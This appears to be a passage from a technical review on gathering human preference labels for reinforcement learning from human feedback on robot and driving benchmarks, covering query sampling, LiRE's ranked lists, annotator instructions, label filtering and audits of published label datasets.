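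When annotators have to choose between two clips, some of their answers will be guesses. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an interface that discouraged its five volunteers from answering "equal" and displayed each clip's total benchmark reward to help with unclear pairs. The volunteers apparently didn't just copy the number, since most of them preferred the clip with the lower total in comparisons like one that the paper illustrates. Behaviour that earns a high reward can still look clumsy. But when volunteers couldn't decide and followed the number, they gave the same label a script would have given. An experiment that compares human labels with scripted ones should therefore hide the benchmark reward from annotators.

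### Random, disagreement and entropy sampling

The simplest sampler picks pairs at random. This needs no reward model, and researchers can prepare all the questions in advance and divide them among any number of annotators. Many of the answers may do little to improve the reward model, though, because it would have predicted them correctly anyway.

Disagreement sampling tries to avoid such questions. Researchers train several reward models on the labels collected so far, usually from different random starting points, and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Entropy sampling instead asks about the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to a coin flip. With $p$ as the predicted probability that A wins, it looks for high values of

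$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

These two rules can choose different pairs. Suppose three reward models give clip A a probability of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being preferred in one pair, and all three give it 0.5 in another. Both pairs average 0.5, so the entropy of the average is at its maximum of 0.69 for each. The variance is 0.11 for the first pair and zero for the second. Disagreement sampling would select the first pair, where at least two of the three probabilities must be wrong. Entropy sampling might select the second, which could be a tie.

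Yuan and colleagues tested all three samplers with new crowd labels, 100 for each. For disagreement sampling, they collected labels for 20 random pairs, trained the reward models, collected labels for the 40 pairs with the highest variance, then retrained and collected 40 more. Entropy sampling followed the same schedule. They trained an MLP reward model on each set of labels and ran IQL with three random seeds. The table gives normalised scores with standard deviations.

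| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |

The AntMaze row is doubtful. Its random entry has the same mean and standard deviation as the main result for a different algorithm, CQL, with an MLP reward model and the full set of crowd labels. Its entropy entry is identical to the main result for IQL with the full set. Two exact matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying mistake seems the best explanation. The row shouldn't count as evidence for any sampler until someone reruns the experiment.

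On hopper-medium-replay, disagreement sampling scores about 20 points higher than random sampling, a large gap compared with the spread between seeds. The reward also matters on this dataset, since IQL scored 34 points higher with the true reward than with the best alternative in experiments by Li and colleagues. But the test seems to use only one set of 100 labels per sampler. If so, the spread between the three seeds would reflect noise in training but not chance differences in which pairs were drawn and who labeled them.

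Results with scripted labels and larger budgets are less encouraging for disagreement sampling. Choi and colleagues compared random pairs with the disagreement method of Shin and colleagues on their own eight Meta-World replay datasets. With 500 labels, the average success rate across the tasks was 40.4% for random pairs and 42.5% for disagreement. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 43.8% and 43.0%. Disagreement sampling may help most when labels are very scarce, but the studies also differ in their tasks and label sources, so comparing them can't establish that.

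A pair that would be informative if answered correctly may also be hard for a person to answer. Metz and colleagues cite *Asking Easy Questions* (2020), a study with 27 participants, as evidence that choosing questions by how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty works well with people. Choosing pairs by model disagreement alone ignores whether the annotator can see the difference between the clips. It also makes annotators work in rounds, waiting while the models retrain, and it picks pairs that suit the models in use at the time. Random pairs are safer for a dataset that other groups will reuse with different reward models.

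### LiRE's ranked lists

A sampler decides which pairs to ask about, and each answer normally gives one labelled pair. LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, gets more labelled pairs from the same number of answers by inserting each new segment into a ranked list. The annotator still sees two clips per question and has three possible answers. The annotator first compares the new segment with one from the middle of the list. If it is better, the search continues in the upper half; if worse, in the lower half. If the answer is "equal", the new segment joins the other segment's group and the search stops.

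Here is how it would go with eight segments, A to H, and no ties:

| New segment | Answers about the new segment | List afterwards, worst to best | Questions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none needed | A | 0 |
| B | better than A | A B | 1 |
| C | better than A, worse than B | A C B | 3 |
| D | worse than C, worse than A | D A C B | 5 |
| E | better than A, worse than C | D A E C B | 7 |
| F | better than E, C and B | D A E C B F | 10 |
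| G | worse than E, better than D, worse than A | D G A E C B F | 13 |
| H | better than E, worse than B, better than C | D G A E C H B F | 16 |

Eight segments form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the list gives a label for each. The annotator compared 16 of these pairs, and the other 12 labels follow from the order. For example, the annotator never compared D with B, but D is worse than A and A is worse than B. Eight segments without ties take 13 to 17 questions, depending on the order in which they arrive. Sixteen independent questions would have given only 16 labels but covered up to 32 different segments, so LiRE produces more labels per segment but covers fewer segments.

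The trade-off becomes more extreme as the list grows. Choi and colleagues usually stop a list after 100 answers and start another. In their scripted experiments, each such list held about 47 segments and gave about 11 labelled pairs per answer. Ties reduce the benefit, because a list with many ties has fewer distinct ranks. When Choi and colleagues made the scripted teacher answer "equal" more often, LiRE's success rate fell, and on one task it was about the same as with independent pairs.

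The 12 extra labels help even though they follow logically from the 16 answers. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the information a list carries about the strength of preferences. If C beats B and B beats A, a reward model trained on all three pairs should learn that C is further from A than from B. Independent pairs rarely share a segment, so they can't link preferences this way.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the plain sums of the scores, which it keeps positive:

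$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

This linear version spreads out the scores of good segments more, and some of LiRE's advantage comes from it. On box-close, with 500 scripted labels and short training, LiRE reached 52% success, against 10% for independent pairs. The linear formula alone gave 11% and the ranked lists alone 23%, so LiRE's lead needed both changes. With 5,000 passes over the labels and the usual exponentials instead of the linear formula, ranked lists raised the success rate from 32% to 83%. On sweep, under the same conditions, they made almost no difference (94% without and 92% with).

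The interface in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is also designed to get more from each answer. It lets annotators explore a visual hierarchy of behaviours and choose whole groups to compare. They therefore control the questions, whereas LiRE's annotators see a fixed sequence of pairs and don't have to look at a list.

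### LiRE with real human answers

Choi and colleagues ran one experiment with human labels, using a new dataset for Meta-World's button-press-topdown task, in which the arm presses a button from above. One author gave 200 answers for each of three ways of collecting pairs. The first was independent pairs. The second was SeqRank, a 2023 method by Hwang and colleagues that compares each new segment with one collected earlier and builds only short ranked lists. The third was LiRE, with two lists of 100 answers each. The table gives success rates in percent.

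| Collection method | Usual exponential formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 38.0 ± 8.9 | 43.3 ± 25.7 |
| SeqRank | 40.9 ± 10.7 | 74.1 ± 10.0 |
| LiRE | 78.3 ± 6.6 | 90.7 ± 7.6 |

LiRE's lead over independent pairs is about 40 points with the exponential formula and 47 with the linear one, far more than training noise would explain. This is good evidence that ranked lists can work with one careful expert, but much weaker evidence that they work with crowd workers or on other tasks. The annotator had an interest in the outcome and almost certainly knew which method was in use, since LiRE keeps showing the same new clip until it finds a place for it in the list. The experiment also didn't include scripted labels on the same dataset, so it can't show whether human labels help LiRE more or less than scripted ones.

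### When answers are not transitive

LiRE relies on preferences being transitive, meaning that if an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Even careful annotators can violate this assumption. One might prefer A to B for its speed and B to C for its steadiness, but prefer C to A because C gets closer to the goal. If the segments arrive in alphabetical order, LiRE ranks B below A, then places C at the bottom after the annotator prefers B to C. It records A as preferred to C although the annotator never compared them. A different order of arrival would produce a different list from the same preferences. If pairs were chosen independently, they could include all three comparisons, and the data would at least show the contradiction.

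Ties can cause the same problem even for a scripted teacher. Choi and colleagues use one that answers "equal" when two totals differ by less than 12.5. For segments with totals of 100, 110 and 120, this teacher labels the first two equal and the last two equal, but it prefers 120 to 100. If LiRE compares both the 100 and the 120 with the 110, it puts all three in one group, and the list records a tie between 100 and 120 where the teacher would have preferred 120.

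One wrong answer can also reverse several pairs. Suppose the annotator in the worked example wrongly says that H is worse than E. The search moves to the lower half, where correct answers place H just below E. This reverses two of the 28 pairs, H with E and H with C. If H belonged at the top, the same mistake would reverse four. In a list of 47 segments, a wrong first answer about the best one could reverse more than 20 pairs, whereas a wrong answer to an independent question reverses only one.

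LiRE nevertheless coped well with random mistakes. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the scripted answers, its success rate fell less than that of independent pairs. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% wrong answers did better than independent pairs with none. Random reversals tend to push segments in both directions, though, so this doesn't test an annotator whose preferences are consistently circular. A reward model that gives each clip a single total can't represent circular preferences, however the labels were collected. Choi and colleagues suggest building a separate list for each quality, such as speed or steadiness, but leave this to future work.

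Ranked lists are also harder to divide among workers, because each question depends on the previous answer. A platform with 100 annotators could give each one a separate list, so that a list reflects only one person's standards. But a careless worker would then spoil a whole list instead of a few scattered pairs, so catching that worker early would matter more.

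## Instructing annotators and rejecting bad labels

Workers can spoil a set of labels by being careless or by misunderstanding the task. Researchers therefore write instructions, show worked examples and reject workers whose answers look wrong. These steps make the labels more consistent, but also closer to what the researchers already believed. That matters if the labels are meant to show how human judgement differs from a benchmark reward.

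### Rules for robots that fall

Kim and colleagues wrote short instructions for their own labelling, and Yuan and colleagues wrote longer ones for crowd workers. The two sets are very similar, down to the examples of abnormal walking (using only one leg, slipping).

| Task | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | A robot that walks abnormally or is about to fall ranks lower, even if it went further. If the two are almost tied, the greater distance wins. | The same rule. If both robots walk abnormally, the winner is the one that stays normal for longer or goes further. |
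| Hopper | A robot that lands unsteadily ranks lower, even if it went further. Distance breaks ties. | A robot that is unstable or about to fall loses to one that hops normally. Otherwise as for Walker2d. |
| AntMaze | A robot that has fallen, hovers or heads away from the goal ranks lower, even if it is closer to the goal. The distance moved breaks ties. | A robot that falls, stops or heads the wrong way loses to one that walks normally. Otherwise the robot closer to the goal wins. |

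These rules determine the answer to some comparisons in advance. Suppose one walker covers five metres but begins to topple at the end, while another covers three metres steadily. The benchmark reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up. If neither robot has fallen yet, both earn the same bonus, so a scripted teacher will normally pick the five-metre clip. Under both sets of instructions, annotators must pick the three-metre clip.

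In an AntMaze example from Kim and colleagues, the script picked the ant nearer the goal, but the human annotator rejected that ant because it had flipped over. They take this as a sign that people balance several objectives. That is a fair reading of their own labels, since they presumably wrote the rule about flipped ants because they agreed with it. A crowd worker who gives the same answer under the same rule may only be following the instructions.

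Small differences in wording can also change the labels. Suppose two ants are both walking properly towards the goal. The first has moved four metres and is ten metres from the goal, while the second has moved two metres and is three metres from it. An annotator would choose the first ant under Kim and colleagues' tie-break and the second under Yuan and colleagues'. Pooling the two AntMaze label sets therefore mixes two definitions of the better clip.

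Other parts of the instructions are hard to apply. Both teams tell annotators that the walker and hopper should use little energy, but none of the rules refers to energy again, and effort is hard to see in a video. Yuan and colleagues also don't make clear how to label two abnormal walkers if one stays upright longer and the other goes further.

### Instructions that a program could follow

Some of the crowd instructions are close to a script. In Adroit's door task, the door that opens wider wins, and the faster opening wins if the angles are the same. The driving instructions even contain numbers. For driving along a straight road, Yuan and colleagues gave these rules in order of priority:

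1. A car that reaches the endpoint beats one that doesn't, and a car that collides or goes out of bounds loses to one that doesn't.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 m/s, the faster car wins.
3. A car that always stays in the target lane beats one that doesn't.
4. Annotators may answer "equal" if the cars spend similar time in the target lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s.

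The instructions for turning left at a crossing are simpler. Annotators apply the first rule, then pick the faster car, and can answer "equal" if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 m/s. A program with access to the simulator's speeds could apply these rules more accurately than a person can. Trained policies drive through the crossing at about 10 m/s, so 0.2 m/s is a 2% difference, or one metre over a five-second clip. On the straight road, if both cars stay in the target lane and their speeds differ by 1 m/s, no rule picks a winner, and the difference is too large for "equal".

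Human labels for driving can still differ from scripted ones because the scripted teacher's reward combines eight factors. The Atari games leave much less room for disagreement. For Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert, Yuan and colleagues told annotators to prefer the clip that scores more, and the game score is also the benchmark reward. An annotator who followed this instruction perfectly would reproduce the scripted label, so any disagreement must come from mistakes, ties or annotators who used their own judgement instead. Annotators were also asked to play each game for at least ten minutes before labelling, which should help them follow the action.

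### Worked examples and filtering in Uni-RLHF

None of the roughly 100 paid workers had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, so written rules alone might not have been enough. For each task, Yuan and colleagues answered five example queries and explained their reasoning in detail.

Yuan and colleagues also filtered labels during collection. They included a small number of queries that experts had already answered, compared the workers' answers with the experts', and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. This differs from methods that keep noisy labels and correct for the noise during training. They don't give the threshold, so another group can't reproduce the filter exactly.

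During annotation, the researchers checked the answers for common problems and improved the task instructions. This is sensible, but labels from before and after a revision may follow different rules. A dataset should record which version of the instructions each worker saw.

To test the whole process, Yuan and colleagues first had experts label 300 segments of the left-turn driving task. Five crowd participants (the paper's wording could also mean five groups) then labelled 100 each in three settings. The first setting gave them only the task description, the second added the five worked examples, and the third also added the filter. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98%.

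This is good evidence that people without training in robotics can learn a clear rule from a page of text and five examples. It is much weaker evidence about the other tasks. The left-turn task has the simplest driving rules, and most of its comparisons depend on whether a car crashed, whether it arrived and how fast it went. Whether a hopper's landing is unsteady is more subjective, and even experts may not agree 98% of the time on such questions. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores generated images by how much people are likely to prefer them, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs and reached only 80% agreement.

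The researchers also checked the labels only against expert answers. They supplied the rules, the examples and the expert answers, so the 98% measures how well workers learned to answer as the researchers would. If the researchers had overlooked something that matters in driving, the workers would have learned to overlook it too. The researchers don't report how often two experts agreed with each other, or compare policies trained on filtered and unfiltered labels.

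The filter's contribution is the hardest to interpret, because discarding labels that disagree with experts raises agreement with experts almost automatically. To find out whether the filter picks better workers, researchers need to measure agreement on queries that were not used for filtering. Practice could also explain some of the improvement if the same participants went through the three settings in order.

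### Training people to fit a preference model

Instructions can also tell people how to compare two clips. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare the clips' sums of rewards. If they don't, researchers can change the formula, as Kim and colleagues did, or try to change people's answers, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

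In their main task, a delivery van moves around a grid. An ordinary move loses 1 point and a coin earns 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Participants learned these values by driving the van, then compared pairs of paths that were mostly three moves long. The researchers therefore knew the reward function participants had learned, which they wouldn't in ordinary labelling.

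They looked mainly at two ways of comparing paths. Partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Regret is the amount by which the clip's moves reduce the best total that the van could have earned. When moves have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most that the van can still earn from position $s$. For example, put the van six moves from its destination on a plain road, so that the best possible total is five moves at −1 plus 50, or 45.

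| Path | Reward so far | Best later reward | Best final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| B: three moves away, the last onto a coin | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |

B is better by 1 point under partial return, but A is better by 5 under regret. An annotator who considers where the van is heading will pick A, and a reward model trained on the assumption that labels reflect partial return will then learn an incorrect reward for coins.

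Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group that they steered towards one of the two rules. They tried three ways of steering:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen. This was a proof of concept, because an ordinary labelling project doesn't know the rewards.
- They trained participants to calculate the number, gave them an example of how to use it, and had them practise on 12 pairs with feedback. Participants then labelled 50 pairs without feedback. A follow-up experiment used the same training but moved participants to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards.
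- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table shows the percentage of answers that match each rule when the rule is applied without noise.

| Method | Rule | People (steered/control) | Control | Steered |
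|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | partial return | 39/42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Numbers on screen | regret | 43/42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | partial return | 10/10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | regret | 10/10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new task | partial return | 10/10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new task | regret | 10/10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Different question | partial return | 9/9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
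| Different question | regret | 9/9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Training in regret didn't make people's answers on the new task fit regret any better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. On a seven-point scale, the regret-trained group rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4, against 1.2 for the group trained in partial return, and rated its own skill at the calculation at 4.6, against 6.0. Training also had less room to improve the answers, since 73% of the control group's already matched regret. Even so, reward functions learned from the regret-trained group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour on the new task more often than those from the control group's.

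Closer agreement with a rule didn't always produce a better reward function. In the original training experiment, regret training made it easier to learn a reward that led to near-optimal driving. Partial-return training did not, even though it changed the answers more. The likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary. Adding 2 to the reward of every move doesn't change the comparison between any two three-move paths, but an ordinary move then earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the van does best by driving around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule this out. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computed labels, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often. Hopper and walker2d may have a similar problem, because a fall ends the episode while annotators usually see clips of equal length.

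The wording of the question had modest effects that depended on the setting. In another follow-up, where tunnels moved the van to random places, neither of two alternative questions significantly increased agreement with its intended rule.

The groups were also small, with only nine or ten people in each. The significance tests compare hundreds of individual answers, but answers from the same person are likely to resemble each other. Attention and comprehension checks removed 19 of 49 participants from the original training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

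### Shaping preferences or measuring them

One objection is that this kind of training produces the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person turns their underlying reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. They also considered whether the training taught people the van's rewards more thoroughly. If it had, the trained group's answers should have fitted both rules better, but the answers of people trained in partial return fitted regret worse than the control group's did.

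The reply is convincing for the van, where the researchers had assigned the reward function and tested whether participants understood it. It is less convincing for a walking robot, where researchers want to learn the annotator's own idea of a good gait. No experiment here tested whether annotators still apply that idea after training, and participants' opinions of the rules give some reason to doubt it. On a seven-point scale, those trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 on average, though they often followed it. Those trained in regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3.

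On the other hand, annotators may have no existing preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. If so, a question like "Which path do you prefer?" would influence the answers too. This weakens the case for treating a neutral question as pure measurement, but it doesn't show that any particular training is harmless.

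Whether it is acceptable to train annotators depends on the purpose of the labels. If researchers know what the robot should do and need people to communicate it, training is much like writing good instructions. If the labels are evidence about how people judge behaviour, training can determine the result in advance. For example, annotators trained to add up rewards would give labels that suit an MLP reward model, so those labels couldn't fairly test whether a transformer reward model describes human judgement better.

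### A procedure for collecting labels

The following steps would make a new dataset easier to trust. Several come from work on images and text, where crowd labelling is more common, so the numbers may need adjusting for robot clips.

1. Run a pilot on every task. At least two researchers should independently label the same 50 to 100 pairs, discuss the ones on which they differ, and revise the instructions. They should then fix the wording before paid work begins. If the experts still disagree about a pair, it isn't suitable for deciding that a worker is wrong.

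2. Build two expert check sets, one for rejecting workers and another for measuring the accuracy of those who remain. Some checks should appear unannounced during the work, because a worker can pass an entry test and then stop paying attention. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The researchers later asked for a written reason for 28% of the answers and removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. Written reasons would be useful for robot clips too, because they could reveal whether "equal" meant equally good or too hard to judge.

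3. Set the threshold before seeing the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their comprehension cut-off by looking at a histogram of the scores, which leaves room for adjusting it to suit the outcome. For *HPSv3*, annotators had to answer at least 16 of 20 expert-labelled pairs correctly before they could start. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing such a test:

| Worker's true accuracy | Chance of at least 16 out of 20 |
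|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 75% | 41% |
| 85% | 83% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

The test is very good at catching people who guess, but whether a worker with 75% accuracy passes is largely due to chance. Reliably distinguishing workers with 75% accuracy from those with 85% takes many more checks.

4. Repeat some queries after a few days, with the left and right clips swapped. Repeats measure consistency without assuming that the experts are right. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard and a person gives their usual answer with probability $q$. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then $q^2 +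 (1-q)^2$, and 68% corresponds to $q = 0.8$. A threshold of 95% agreement with experts would be unreasonable for questions like these.

5. Publish raw agreement together with a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common choice for two annotators, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If annotators choose left and right equally often, 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.96. But kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5%, yet kappa was zero, because chance alone would give the same agreement. Readers need both numbers and the count of each answer.

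6. Release the rejected labels too, marked with the reason for rejection. Filters can remove a large part of the data. For *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), researchers gave each annotator five test questions among 50 tasks. They removed people who failed the tests, gave the same response more than 80% of the time or disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. This removed 58% of about 1.15 million annotations. They then dropped questionnaires with low agreement, and average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic for any number of annotators. Some of this increase is automatic, since the researchers removed the cases with the most disagreement. Filtering can change conclusions as well: when Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from language-model data,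 the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The two main sources of human labels for these benchmarks left out several of these steps, or at least did not report them.

| Step | Kim and colleagues (expert labels) | Yuan and colleagues (crowd labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | not reported | one driving task |
| Expert check set | not needed for rejecting workers, as experts gave the labels | yes |
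| Threshold | not applicable | used, but value not given |
| Repeated queries | not reported | not reported |
| Agreement between people | not reported | 98% with experts on one driving task |
| Rejected labels | not applicable | not reported |

The most serious omission is a measure of how often annotators agree with each other on the locomotion tasks. Without it, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the scripted teacher comes from a shared human judgement or one annotator's guess. Other groups can still measure this agreement with little effort wherever the queries are public. Watching 100 of Yuan and colleagues' locomotion queries once, with both clips side by side, takes less than seven minutes.

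## The released label sets and how to reuse them

Once a group publishes its queries and answers, others can test new methods on human judgements without hiring annotators. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 describe human comparisons on the benchmarks above, with about 68,000 queries in total. Crowd workers answered 91% of these queries.

| Source | Who labelled | What they labelled | Queries per dataset | Total | Steps per clip |
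|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | the authors | AntMaze (4 datasets), hopper and walker2d (4), Robomimic Lift and Can (4) | 100 to 1,000 | 4,600 | 100 |
| DPPO team | the authors | halfcheetah (2), Kitchen (2) | 100 or 500 | 800 | 100 |
| Yuan and colleagues | about 100 crowd workers | locomotion, AntMaze, Adroit, driving, Atari, walker (30 in all) | 2,000, or 4,000 for walker | 62,000 | 40 to 200 |
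| Choi and colleagues | one author | Meta-World button-press-topdown | 200 for each of 3 collection methods | 600 | 25 |

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, which presents DPPO, does not specify a licence for its labels, and neither do the papers by Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. Permission to redistribute the labels, including in a corrected version, therefore depends on the terms in each repository.

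### The first expert labels

Kim and colleagues drew their clips at random and gave more labels to the harder datasets. The two medium AntMaze datasets have 100 queries each, and the two large ones have 1,000. For hopper and walker2d, the medium-replay datasets have 500 queries each, and the medium-expert ones have 100. On Robomimic, the proficient-human recordings have 100 queries per task, and the multi-human ones have 500.

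The paper's labelling times fit these counts poorly. Each clip lasts three seconds, so watching 500 queries takes 25 minutes even if both clips in a query play at once.

| Labels | Queries | Stated human time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium | 100 | at most 10 minutes | at most 6 s |
| AntMaze large | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours | 3.6 to 7.2 s |
| Locomotion medium-replay | 500 | at most 10 minutes | at most 1.2 s |
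| Locomotion medium-expert | 100 | 1 to 2 hours | 36 to 72 s |
| Robomimic proficient-human | 100 | at most 10 minutes | at most 6 s |
| Robomimic multi-human | 500 | at most 10 minutes | at most 1.2 s |

The counts are probably right, because the DPPO team downloaded the locomotion labels and found the same numbers. Kim and colleagues may have swapped the two locomotion times, which would give a plausible 7 to 14 seconds per query on medium-replay but wouldn't explain the time reported for the multi-human labels. Several people working in parallel could have finished 500 queries within ten minutes of clock time, although the paper gives the figure as human time. Either way, these times are a bad basis for estimating how long a new expert set would take.

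The release also seems to contain labels that the paper doesn't describe. The DPPO team used 100 queries for each of Adroit's pen-human and pen-cloned datasets and credited them to Kim and colleagues, whose paper doesn't mention Adroit. Nobody has documented which instructions the labellers followed for the pen task, so these 200 labels have the weakest provenance in the expert sets.

### Halfcheetah and Kitchen

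The DPPO team added 500 queries for halfcheetah-medium-replay and 100 each for halfcheetah-medium-expert, kitchen-mixed and kitchen-partial. They wanted to follow Kim and colleagues' procedure exactly but had to guess how to sample the clips, so they picked two recordings at random and then a random clip from each.

This rule can produce very different queries from picking uniformly among all clips. Suppose a dataset has one recording of 1,000 steps and nine of 110 steps. The long recording contains 901 possible 100-step clips, and the nine short ones contain 11 each, or 99 in total. Picking uniformly among the clips draws from the long recording 90% of the time, whereas picking a recording first draws from it 10% of the time. In hopper and walker2d, short recordings often end in a fall, so the rule would change how many falls the annotator sees. It makes no difference on halfcheetah, where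 every recording has 1,000 steps.

The halfcheetah instructions are a bigger problem for combining label sets. The DPPO team's expert rule was to prefer the robot that went further and to use steadier posture only to break ties. Yuan and colleagues told crowd workers to prefer a cheetah that runs normally over one that is unstable, and to compare distance only if both run normally or both run abnormally. If one cheetah covers 12 metres while staggering badly and another covers 10 metres steadily, the first is better under the expert rule and the second under the crowd rule. A reward model trained on both sets would receive contradictory labels even if every labeller followed the instructions. The expert rule is also closer to the benchmark reward, so the expert labels are poorly suited to finding human preferences that a script would miss.

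The Kitchen instructions are more informative. The robot should complete four subtasks in a set order, such as opening the microwave and then moving the kettle. Two other actions, turning on a burner and opening a hinged cabinet, earn nothing. The labellers applied three rules in turn:

1. Prefer the robot that completes more of the required subtasks in order.
2. If they are level, prefer the one that completes fewer of the useless actions.
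3. If they are still level, prefer the one that is working on another required subtask.

A program that only adds up the reward for completed subtasks would label many of these pairs as equal. Human labellers could still see that the arm was reaching for the kettle in one and for the burner in the other.

### Checking the 15 million steps

Yuan and colleagues describe their collection as more than 15 million steps across 30 tasks. This figure is correct if you count both clips in each query.

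| Family | Datasets | Queries each | Steps per clip | Steps in both clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 9 | 2,000 | 200 | 7.2 million |
| AntMaze | 6 | 2,000 | 200 | 4.8 million |
| Adroit | 6 | 2,000 | 50 | 1.2 million |
| Driving | 3 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.6 million |
| Atari | 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.8 million |
| Walker, attribute feedback | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 1.6 million |
| Total | 30 | | | 16.2 million |

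Counting one clip per query gives 8.1 million. For training a reward model, the 58,000 ordinary comparisons are a more useful measure of size than either number, because each query in the first five rows produced one human answer, however long the clips were.

The 30 "tasks" are datasets, and some share a task. Nine cover the same three locomotion robots, and six cover an ant in three mazes. There are 18 distinct tasks if each maze counts separately.

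Many of the 16.2 million steps must also be repeats. Pen-human has only 25 demonstrations, but its 2,000 queries contain 4,000 clips, or 160 per demonstration. At 50 steps a clip, that is 8,000 steps from a recording only a few hundred steps long. If researchers hold back a random set of queries to test a reward model, nearly every test clip will overlap with a training clip, and the model's accuracy will look higher than it is. They can avoid this by splitting the recordings first and dropping queries that mix training and test recordings, but with so few demonstrations, they will lose many queries.

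Collecting a second, independent set of answers would be feasible. If each frame shows one step and the clips play side by side, watching all 62,000 queries once would take 60 hours, or 36 minutes for each of 100 workers. Answering would take longer, especially for the walker, where each query requires five comparisons.

### Gaps in the crowd collection

The most puzzling gap concerns Adroit. Yuan and colleagues report results for policies trained on crowd labels for pen-expert, door-expert and hammer-expert, but their list of label sets and their instructions to annotators include only the "human" and "cloned" versions of these tasks. They may have applied a reward model trained on one of those versions to the expert data, in which case the expert results would test whether a reward model transfers to better behaviour. Or they may have left three label sets off the list. Until someone clarifies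 this, other groups can't reproduce the expert results from the documented labels.

The list omits other answers that the researchers collected:

- the expert and crowd answers from the left-turn pilot, which would show how annotators differ from experts;
- the extra crowd labels for comparing query samplers, 100 for each sampler;
- the keypoint labels for two Maze2D datasets;
- the 200 answers that taught a walker to do front flips.

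The pilot data would be the most valuable of these, since the main collection has no documented repeated queries. Yuan and colleagues store each comparison as two segments and an answer, without the annotator's identity, the time taken or the version of the instructions, so a user can't group the answers by worker. They also discarded labels that failed the expert check and don't describe releasing them, so an estimate of crowd error from the remaining labels would probably be too low.

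The platform supports more datasets than the workers labelled, so the two lists are easy to confuse. For example, the software can display 26 Atari games and all nine Adroit datasets, but the workers labelled five games and six Adroit datasets.

Users of the three driving scenarios need the recordings as well as the labels, because Yuan and colleagues made the recordings themselves. Each scenario has 800 drives by a moderately skilled agent and 200 by an agent that succeeds at least 95% of the time. A simulated step lasts a tenth of a second and the clips play at 15 frames per second, so if each frame shows one step, the annotators watched the cars at 1.5 times normal speed.

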